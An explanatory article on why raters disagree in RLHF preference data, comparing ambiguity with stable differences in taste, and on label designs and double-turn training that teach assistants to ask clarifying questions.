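# Asking clarifying questions or personalising reward models: two responses to disagreement in preference data

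## Why the same split vote can call for different repairs

Companies that build AI assistants tune them partly on human opinion. A person, called a rater, sees one request with two possible answers and picks the one they think is better. This judgement is a preference comparison. The developer uses many comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then uses the scores to train the assistant. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the assistant's users did not rate any of the answers.

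Raters often disagree. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement rates as low as about 65% on preference comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The same split vote can arise because the request had several possible meanings or because the raters want different things. If the request was ambiguous, the assistant should ask what the user meant or cover several meanings in one answer. If the raters want different things, the reward model should depend on who the user is.

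### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard choice:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. To train the model, a developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons.

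The Bradley-Terry formula allows for only one kind of disagreement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the usual assumption that every answer to a given request has one fixed value and that labels vary because each rater has a random bias. Under this assumption, a split vote means the two answers are about equally good.

In one request from MultiPref, a public collection of preference comparisons, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks what it is. Both answers describe a thought experiment. The technical answer discusses a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation, a standard account of what quantum mechanics says about measurement, while the plain answer refers more loosely to the absurd results of applying quantum mechanics. Suppose that raters split evenly between the two.

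A pooled model is trained on everyone's comparisons together, with no information about who made them. If a fraction p of raters choose the technical answer, the training loss on this pair is smallest when logistic(gap) = p, which puts the gap at log(p/(1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of zero and a 51/49 split gives a gap of 0.04, so the gap is a reasonable record of the vote.

The trouble starts when the developer tunes an assistant on these scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that an assistant tuned only to maximise reward would give the 51% answer every time. Developers soften this with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength usually written β. The tuned assistant then produces each answer with a probability proportional to

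(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the starting model produces the two answers equally often. With β = 0.1, a 51/49 vote becomes roughly 60/40 in the assistant's output; with β = 0.01, it becomes 98/2. At an exact tie, the exponential terms cancel and the output depends only on the starting model. If that model gave the technical answer nine times as often as the plain one, the tuned assistant will too, even though half the raters wanted the plain one. Real starting models can strongly favour one answer. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome in which minority preferences almost disappear.

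A pooled model can also favour a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The example can be extended with a third answer that opens plainly and then turns technical. Every rater scores their favourite answer at 3, the mixed answer at 2 and the remaining answer at 0. The mixed answer then beats the plain one 27% of the time among raters who like plain answers and 88% of the time among the others, or 57% overall. It beats the technical answer at the same overall rate, so it ranks first. If raters score the mixed answer at 1 instead of 2, it wins only 43% of the time against each alternative and ranks last. A pooled model therefore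 favours the compromise only when people find it nearly as good as the answer they wanted.

The smaller group in a disagreement can lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of their feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes that information rarer. Poorer students then lose advice they may need to afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience.

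### Two ways to write the same disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. They write the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The definition is deliberately broad, so z can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or even the day of the week. This breadth helps in a proof about pooled models, but a developer choosing a repair needs to know what z is.

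The request about the cat does not say who the explanation is for. One rater may picture a curious twelve-year-old and choose the plain answer, while another pictures an undergraduate and chooses the technical one. Each of the things that a request could reasonably mean is a reading, and the ambiguity explanation is the claim that raters disagree because they took the request in different readings. The score then depends on the reading m:

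P(technical preferred) = Σ_m q(m) · logistic(r(technical, m) − r(plain, m))

where q(m) is the share of raters who adopt reading m. The same person may adopt a different one for the next request.

Alternatively, all the raters pictured the same adult beginner, and some of them simply always want more depth. This is the rater-type explanation: people have stable, different preferences even under the same reading. The score now depends on the person i, and w(i) is that person's share of the votes:

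P(technical preferred) = Σ_i w(i) · logistic(r(technical, i) − r(plain, i))

The two sums are identical when the first formula has two equally common readings, the second has two equally common types of person, and the scores match. No number of anonymous votes on this pair can then distinguish them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that an even vote is also compatible with pure noise or with raters who had no strict preference, and separating these cases takes richer labels than a single anonymous choice.

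The two explanations lead to different predictions about other requests. Suppose the user had added "I'm revising for a physics exam". If ambiguity caused the split, the extra words settle the reading and most raters should switch to the technical answer. If taste caused it, raters who dislike technical prose will still dislike it, and a rater's choice about the cat will help predict the same rater's choice about inflation or photosynthesis. It won't help if readings vary freely from one request to the next.

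Persistent disagreement alone does not prove a difference in taste, though. A primary-school teacher might assume that every request comes from a beginner, and she would then prefer plain answers as consistently as someone with a lifelong distaste for jargon. Her preference would go away once the request specified its audience. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language technology, notes that people with different identities may resolve the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

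Some splits need neither explanation. Xu and Jurgens report a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some disagreement would arise even among identical people. Annotators may also choose one answer while finding the other acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three participants per request. For 79% of the 107 requests, at least two answers each had majority acceptance. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptances at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The result is therefore weak evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints, but it shows that a forced choice can hide how often people find more than one answer acceptable.

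### What raters disagree about

The most direct evidence from real preference data is in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

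They counted a pair as split when raters disagreed about which answer was better, but excluded pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. This is sensible because *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that labelling errors are more common among slight preferences than strong ones. Even with those pairs excluded, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs counted as split.

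To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly drawn split pairs from each dataset and built a list of causes. Three of them then independently labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each. They agreed moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The table gives the share of split pairs to which each cause applied.

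| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
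| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The categories overlap, so each column adds up to about 160%. The samples are also small. With a hundred pairs, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points.

The first row fits the ambiguity explanation fairly well. In one underspecified request, for example, a user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes what such a server is like and the other imitates its command prompt, and both are valid interpretations. The style rows fit the rater-type explanation less clearly, so they may not show that taste is by far the larger problem.

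A split over length, format or complexity may reflect a lasting preference or only what someone wanted from that particular answer. Another request asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers run to 356 and 53 words. Someone who picks the short one may always like short answers, or may have thought this question needed only a quick reply. Format preferences can also depend on the situation, since headings suit a reference note better than a chat. The request about the cat is filed under complexity, which Zhang and colleagues describe in terms of people with different backgrounds and goals, and a person's goals can change within a day even though their background stays the same.

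Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects "individual predilections" and not mistakes. Their evidence supports the second part of that claim better than the first, because their codes describe how two answers to one request differ, and showing stable preferences would require following the same rater across requests. The frequencies do establish that roughly a fifth of split pairs involve plain ambiguity, that between a seventh and a quarter involve errors, which neither repair suits, and that a large group in between could suit either repair.

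### Split pairs get confident scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score the two answers in a contested pair close together, which would help developers identify those pairs. They used Bradley-Terry models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label. For 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they then recorded the probability that the model assigned to the answer it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

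On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.786 on agreed pairs, where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.798 on split pairs. The average rose to 0.820 where raters had significantly preferred opposite answers. Training on every label lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, with almost no difference between them (0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on split ones). On HelpSteer2, the majority-label model was slightly less confident on split pairs (0.722) than on agreed ones (0.751), as it should be.

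Some of this confidence is justified, because a three-to-one vote also counts as split and justifies a probability of 0.75. But unanimous pairs should then score well above that, and they do not. The earlier calculation gave an evenly split pair a gap of zero, but it applies only to pairs that the model has fitted closely. On a new pair, the model extrapolates, presumably from features that usually attract votes, such as length and detail, whether or not people agree about them in that pair.

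A second test confirmed that the gap between scores is no use for detecting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a pair with strongly opposed raters had a smaller gap than a pair without them, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Nemotron, a much larger public reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored lower still, at 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone did not fix the problem among these models from 2024. AI models used to judge other models' answers also tend to pick one answer as better on split pairs. The developer therefore has to look for the disagreement and then decide what to do about it.

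If ambiguity explains the split vote about the cat, the missing fact is who the answer is for, and the assistant can ask. It can also give a hedged answer that covers several readings, such as two plain sentences about the cat followed by a paragraph on the Copenhagen interpretation for anyone who wants it. For preference data, Pitis and colleagues propose specifying the context first and then modelling preferences within it, so that raters judge the same question.

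If the vote split because different types of rater consistently want different depths, asking about depth every time would soon annoy a user whose reply never changes. The repair that fits this case is a user-conditioned reward model, whose score depends on the user, represented by an identifier, a learned vector, a written profile or a record of past choices. When the assistant knows nothing about the user, a developer can still train a distributional reward model, which predicts the spread of people's scores for an answer as well as the average.

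## Collecting labels that separate the two explanations

A developer needs more than one anonymous choice from each rater to find out why raters disagreed. The developer can ask some raters to judge the same pair of answers twice, let them say that neither answer is better, and have them compare the answers again using a version of the request that states what the user meant.

### What the vote leaves open

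Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what a developer can learn from each kind of label. In their model, every rater has a stable type z, which stands for anything lasting about the person. A rater who sees a request with answers A and B responds with +1 (A is better), −1 (B is better) or 0 (no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and answers that are hard to compare). The same person may respond differently on another day, so each type has an average response m(z), between −1 and 1, and a probability a(z) of responding with 0. Three quantities then describe the pair:

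- μ is the average of m(z) across raters, or the overall lean towards A.
- τ is the variance of m(z) across raters. It measures persistent disagreement, the part that remains because each rater would give the same label again.
- α is the average of a(z), or the share of responses with no strict preference.

Persistent disagreement, τ, differs from the spread of the labels. If every rater chooses labels by tossing a coin, the labels split evenly, but each rater's average response is 0, so τ is 0.

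Most labelling interfaces force a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters with no strict preference then pick at random, which gives

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ)/2

A 70/30 vote therefore means that μ is 0.4, and extra votes only make that estimate more precise. The vote limits α to at most 1 − |μ| and τ to at most 1 − α − μ², but every combination within those limits produces the same votes. For the 70/30 vote, α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and if α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

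The even vote about Schrodinger's cat is the most ambiguous. It fits raters who were all wavering (τ = 0, α = 0), two fixed camps (τ = 1, α = 0) and raters with no preference at all (τ = 0, α = 1). For any two of these cases, a test that uses only the votes has at least a 50% chance of error in at least one of them.

Assuming that raters with no preference pick at random makes the forced choice look better than it is. Suppose that 40% of raters have no preference, but three-quarters of them click on the longer answer because it looks more thorough. If the remaining raters split evenly, the vote is 60/40, and the developer gets even μ wrong.

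### Repeats and a "no preference" button

A repeat is two labels from the same rater on the same pair. To see how repeats reveal τ, code each choice as +1 or −1. Two such labels differ with probability (1 − their average product)/2. For two different raters, the average product is μ². For one rater labelling twice, it is the average of m(z)², which equals μ² + τ. So

disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²)/2

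disagreement of a rater with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and the first minus the second is τ/2.

If two raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater disagrees with themselves 15% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.70. If self-disagreement is 45%, τ is only 0.10. If the raters form two equal camps, members of each camp choose their side's answer about 92% of the time when τ is 0.70, but only about 66% of the time when τ is 0.10. In the second case, most of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency.

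The derivation assumes that a rater's two labels are independent once the rater's type is fixed. A rater who remembers the first choice and sticks to it will inflate τ, so the developer should leave a gap between sittings. Swapping the order of the answers also helps, because otherwise a rater who habitually clicks on the left will appear to have a firm opinion about the content.

Repeats do not measure α, because a rater with no preference who picks at random looks the same as a rater who is wavering. A "no preference" button measures α directly, but not τ on its own. A developer can get both from the same labels by offering the button at both sittings, counting how often raters press it, and replacing each press with a coin toss before applying the identity above. The button does not distinguish between ties, refusals and answers the rater found impossible to compare, so it is useful to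 ask raters why they pressed it.

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two estimates into a rule:

- If α is above its threshold, query.
- If α is at or below its threshold and τ is above its own, personalise.
- If neither is above its threshold, denoise.

Denoising means treating the disagreement as random error and averaging it out. "Query" here means that the developer should collect richer feedback or hold off from a decision, not that the user should be asked a clarifying question. Querying takes priority because it is the cautious response when many raters have no strict preference. The paper's simulation sets both thresholds to 0.15, which is not evidence that 0.15 suits real data. With α at 0.05, the developer should personalise for the pair with τ = 0.70 and denoise the pair with τ = 0.10.

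The rule has no separate recommendation for ambiguous requests, and ambiguity can lead to any of its three recommendations. Raters who read the request one way today and another way next month disagree with themselves, so τ stays low and the rule recommends denoising. Raters who notice both readings may press "no preference", which raises α. Raters who always choose the same reading raise τ, so the rule recommends personalising.

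### How many labels this takes

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many labels are enough to apply the rule correctly to every pair. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value of τ or α and its threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. The requirements for each pair are

repeats ≥ (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

single labels ≥ (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

labels with the "no preference" option ≥ (2/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

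For a margin of 0.1, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is about 9.4, so each pair needs about 30,000 repeats, 120,000 single labels and 1,900 labels with the option. MultiPref has only four labels per pair.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because they come from a general worst-case inequality and guarantee that all 100 decisions are right at once. For a single pair whose vote is even and well measured, the exact variance formulas in the same paper show that a little under 400 repeats give τ a 95% margin of about ±0.1. That is still far more repeats than any developer is likely to collect.

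The paper's simulation used much smaller samples. Each pair had 512 single labels, between 2 and 64 repeats, and the same number of labels with the option. There were three kinds of pair: mostly noise (τ and α both 0.02), stable disagreement (τ = 0.35, α = 0.02) and frequent indifference (τ = 0.02, α = 0.35). The votes followed the same distribution in all three, so a rule that used only votes did little better than chance. Adding repeats identified stable disagreement but not indifference, adding the option identified indifference but not stable disagreement, and only adding both reliably identified all three kinds.

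This success is consistent with the large bounds because the simulation measured how often the rule was right, not whether it was right every time. With 64 repeats on an evenly split pair, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so a pair whose true τ is 0.02 would have an estimate above the 0.15 threshold about one time in seven. Saravanan and colleagues also generated all the labels from the model in their proofs, so the simulation tests the algebra but not whether real raters behave as the model assumes.

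In practice, a developer has to pool similar pairs, such as all explanations of scientific terms where one answer is more technical than the other. The identity still holds for the pool because it involves only averages. The gap between the two average disagreement rates equals half the average τ. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 pairs, one rater labels twice and another randomly chosen rater labels once. If the disagreement rate is 0.50 between raters and 0.15 within the same rater, the average τ is 0.70, with a margin of about ±0.08. A developer could learn almost nothing about any single pair from those 3,000 labels. The average also doesn't show how τ varies across pairs. An average τ of 0.35 could mean moderate disagreement everywhere or two fixed camps on about a third of the pairs.

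### How consistent real raters are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people score a model's answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale. When one person had scored two nearly identical items, the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

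In PRISM, 136 of 683 such cases (20%) were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own cases, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one averages over cases or over people. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 cases were inconsistent, based on 100 raters and seven pairs of prompts. This overstates the problem, because in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other and a careful rater could score it higher. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, 12% differed by 16 to 30 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

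Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt inconsistently. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to raters who had no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. These attributions rest on the researchers' judgement of the content. Because they picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases don't show how common inconsistency is.

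A developer can't use any of these rates directly in the identity for τ, because they describe scores rather than choices. Someone who scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the answers in the same order. The developer therefore needs raters to repeat the comparison task itself. A rater's consistency across those repeats also limits how accurately any personalised model can predict their choices.

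Dropping inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the two groups as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. It is safer to use repeats to measure the noise and keep everyone's labels.

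### A stable reading looks like a stable taste

Suppose two raters compare two answers to "What are the basic rules of football?", one about soccer and the other about American football. A rater from Leeds always takes "football" to mean soccer, and a rater from Dallas always takes it to mean American football, so each repeats their own label perfectly. The estimate of τ is high and the rule recommends personalising, although neither rater would object to the other answer if the question were about the other sport.

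More repeats will not separate differences in interpretation from differences in values, because someone who always applies the same interpretation passes every consistency check. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ can reflect lasting differences in how people interpret a task as well as differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

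The developer can separate the two explanations by writing a separate version of the request for each reading and asking the same raters to compare the same answers again. The football request becomes "What are the basic rules of soccer?" in one version and "What are the basic rules of American football?" in the other. The raters from Leeds and Dallas should now agree on both.

The request about the cat is a harder case, since many people would accept either answer. One restated version could begin "My twelve-year-old asked me about this" and another "I'm studying quantum mechanics at university". Suppose the disagreement rates for the original request were 0.50 between raters and 0.15 within them, so that τ was 0.70. If the rates under each restated version are 0.17 and 0.15, τ has fallen to 0.04, and almost all of the persistent disagreement came from different readings of the request.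 If they are 0.48 and 0.15, τ is still 0.66, which suggests that raters differ in taste. A drop to 0.40 would suggest a mixture. Disagreement caused by a reading that the developer fails to list will be counted as taste, so it helps to ask raters, after they have chosen, what they thought the user wanted.

The same people should judge every version, so that the developer can count how many raters switch answers when the reading changes and how many choose the plain answer for both the child and the undergraduate. Raters should make both judgements of the original request first, because seeing the alternatives may change how they read it.

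The restated request also needs careful wording. If it says "I'd like a short answer", nearly everyone will choose the short answer, and a real difference in taste will look like ambiguity. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* describes the extreme case, where the added context names the preferred answer. Predicting the choice is then trivial, and the only difficulty is working out which context applies. For this test, the added words should describe the user's situation and leave the rater to decide which answer suits it.

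### Preferences that reverse with the context

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples around reversals of this kind. In each pair, the same request and the same two answers appear with two different contexts, and the preferred answer changes with the context. One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay about nutrition and history is better for a student finishing a nutrition project, while the one about sales and supply chains is better for a student entering a business competition. Some contexts are scenarios like these, and others are short criteria listing what a good answer should include.

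Without the context, the models tested chose the designated answer about half the time, as the design intended. With the context, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 90% of the time for criteria and 75% for scenarios. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the dataset reached 98% and 96%. In a check of 100 examples, human judgements matched the dataset's labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

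So people can agree strongly once they know the context, even when the request alone gives no basis for choosing. The dataset can't tell us how many real split votes would disappear if raters knew the context, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples and the researchers designed them so that the context would decide the answer. The human check also covered only judgements with a stated context, whereas the test described above needs the same raters to judge the original request too.

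Pitis and colleagues also derive a bound that helps with deciding which labels to buy. Write Δ for the true gap between two answers' scores on the original request, and Δ_z for the gap when the context is z. A hat marks the model's estimate, and p(z) is the probability of each context given the request. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z)·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging answers when the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context. Suppose the technical answer about the cat is 2 points better for undergraduates and 2 points worse for children, and half of the requests come from each group. A model that estimates both gaps correctly but puts the undergraduates' share of requests at 70% will rate the technical answer 0.8 points higher, when the true average gap is zero. More comparisons within each context cannot correct this error.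 The developer would need labels for what users meant, and Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time may sometimes be better spent supplying context than ranking answers to vague requests.

It would be cheaper to use an AI model instead of human raters in the restated-request test, but some models ignore the added context. Pitis and colleagues told several models that they were looking for bad answers and should rate poor ones higher. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still agreed with the ordinary preference 86% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed 31% of the time. A model that ignores the restated reading would keep choosing the same answer, which the developer could mistake for a stable taste. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, but a developer should check any model against human raters before relying on it.

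The table sets out what a developer would expect to see under each cause of a split vote.

| Cause | Same request, second sitting | "No preference" button | Restated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or wavering choices | Label often changes | Rarely used | Raters still waver |
| No strict preference | Label changes at random if forced | Often used | Often still used |
| Reading that varies from day to day | Label often changes | Sometimes used | Raters agree within each reading |
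| Stable reading | Label stays the same | Rarely used | Raters agree within each reading |
| Stable taste | Label stays the same | Rarely used | Raters still disagree |

### Following raters across requests

Restating requests takes work, so it helps to know which ones to restate first. If the developer keeps an identifier for each rater, a variance decomposition can show whether disagreement varies with the item, the rater or the combination of the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a language inference dataset, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

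The answer depended on how Chew and colleagues defined an error. When an error was a departure from the consensus label, items differed far more than annotators did. The variance on the log-odds scale was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds of labelling. Items marked as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of an error, but the researchers derived that mark from the annotation patterns themselves, so some of the association is built in. When an error was a label that its own annotator later rejected, the variance was 1.41 between annotators and close to zero between items. Annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which fits the idea that each had settled on a reading that made sense to them.

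A further analysis covered 7,710 judgements of whether a label and its explanation were valid. Of the variance assigned to the model's four sources, about half came from the judge, 40% from the item, 10% from the pairing of author and judge, and 1% from the author. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual differences describe this task better than a single shared truth does.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Variation between judges may only mean that some people approve labels more readily than others. The author-judge combinations are more informative because they show who finds whose reasoning acceptable, but they include people judging their own work, and a tendency to approve of one's own labels would raise that figure. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people differ. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may agree consistently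 because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. The study is still a useful model for a developer, even though its labels concern inference rather than preference.

For preference comparisons, a developer could fit something like

log-odds that rater i chooses A on pair q = θ_q + b_i·x_q + d_iq

θ_q is the general popularity of A on this pair, and x_q measures how the answers differ on some feature, such as how much longer or more technical A is. The coefficient b_i is the rater's usual lean towards that feature, and d_iq is anything lasting about the rater's view of this one pair. Estimating d_iq separately from noise requires repeats. If b_i varies widely between raters, their choices on other requests will help predict the next one, as the rater-type explanation predicts. If most of the persistent variation is in d_iq, the disagreement is stable but specific to each request,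 as with football, and a rater's past choices will help much less. A large b_i doesn't prove that the lean is a taste, since the primary-school teacher who always pictures a beginner would have one too, but it does help identify which requests to restate.

Results from Pitis and colleagues suggest how much such a lean might explain. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 1,000 pairs of examples in the role of five invented users. Their trained reward model matched 80% of those labels when it had the user's profile, 76% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 of the user's choices, and 53% with no profile. The results show that a reward model can recover a lasting preference from a modest number of choices if one exists, but because an AI model played the users, they don't measure how many real people have one.

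A first study could take 1,000 recent pairs from one category and two plausible readings of each request. One rater judges the original request twice, some weeks apart, and then judges each restated version twice. A second rater judges all three versions once, again starting with the original. Every comparison has a "no preference" button, and the answers swap places between sittings. This gives nine labels per pair and 9,000 in total, compared with about 40,000 in MultiPref. If each rater also sees many different requests, the same labels can be used for the variance decomposition.

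## Training an assistant to ask, or to answer several readings at once

If raters stop disagreeing when a request is restated, they had been reading it differently. The assistant can then ask which reading the user meant, or give a hedged answer that covers several. Ordinary preference comparisons are a poor way to teach it to ask.

### Why assistants rarely ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that assistants tend to pick one reading of a request and answer it because raters never see the answer a clarifying question would have led to. When a rater compares a reply that explains the rules of soccer with one that asks "Do you mean soccer or American football?", the question looks unfinished. A rater who had soccer in mind already has everything they wanted from the first reply.

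Models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, and failure to notice the ambiguity is probably only part of the reason. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries whose annotators wrote out the possible readings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models nearly always did so, and none requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

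The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking may be smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at recognising ambiguity came from a bias towards calling questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, with about 90% accuracy on clear questions and only 15–27% on ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer may have discouraged clarifying questions. All ten models are also now old. Su and Cardie plausibly blame the rewards used in training, but they did not test this by training a model with different rewards.

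### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed judging the assistant's first reply by the answer that the user ends up with. They call the resulting labels double-turn preferences, because an assistant that asks a question takes two turns to finish the job. For each request, the developer would do the following:

1. Collect the readings of the request, along with the answer that a user with each reading expects.
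2. Have the assistant write several possible first replies. The researchers used six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Put each question to one simulated user per reading. The simulated user is a language model that knows which answer its user expects and replies accordingly.
4. Generate a final answer for each user from the request, the question and the reply.
5. Score each question by the share of users whose final answer matches the one they expected. Score the direct answer by the share of users it satisfies straight away.
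6. Prefer the first reply with the higher score. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

The researchers then trained the assistant on these labels with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model.

Suppose four users ask "What are the basic rules of football?" Two mean soccer, one means American football and one means Australian rules. A direct answer about soccer serves two of the four and scores 0.5. The question "Do you mean soccer or American football?" leads to the right rules for three of them and scores 0.75, so it is preferred to the direct answer. The fourth user cannot answer it truthfully, and the method counts that as a failure. The question "Which kind of football do you mean?" could score 1, because all four users can answer it truthfully.

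Suppose that all four ask how many players a soccer team has on the pitch. The direct answer, eleven, serves everyone. Asking whether they mean the men's or the women's game would also get everyone to eleven, so the two replies tie, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

Only the tie rule counts against asking. If a direct answer serves 50 users out of 100 and a question serves 51, the question wins, even though all 100 users have to reply and only one more of them benefits. The score also does not reflect why users want different answers. If half of them always want technical prose, "How much detail would you like?" will beat any single answer, and the assistant will learn to ask it even of people whose reply never changes. The method therefore does not replace the tests for telling ambiguity from taste.

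Human raters could replace the simulated users by replying to each question and then judging the final answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi only simulated this, using datasets that already contained answers from several annotators.

### What double-turn training achieved

The researchers trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. Annotators had marked 1,172 as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The main measure was F1, scored from 0 to 100, which is higher when a system gives more of the expected answers and fewer others. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to ask questions that scored well under Starling, a public reward model built from ordinary single-turn comparisons.

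| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with Starling's scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking candidate questions by double-turn preferences beat ranking them with the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the paper summarises as a 4–5% gain. Both systems always asked a question and differed only in this ranking, so the result supports the claim that single-turn labels are bad at identifying useful questions.

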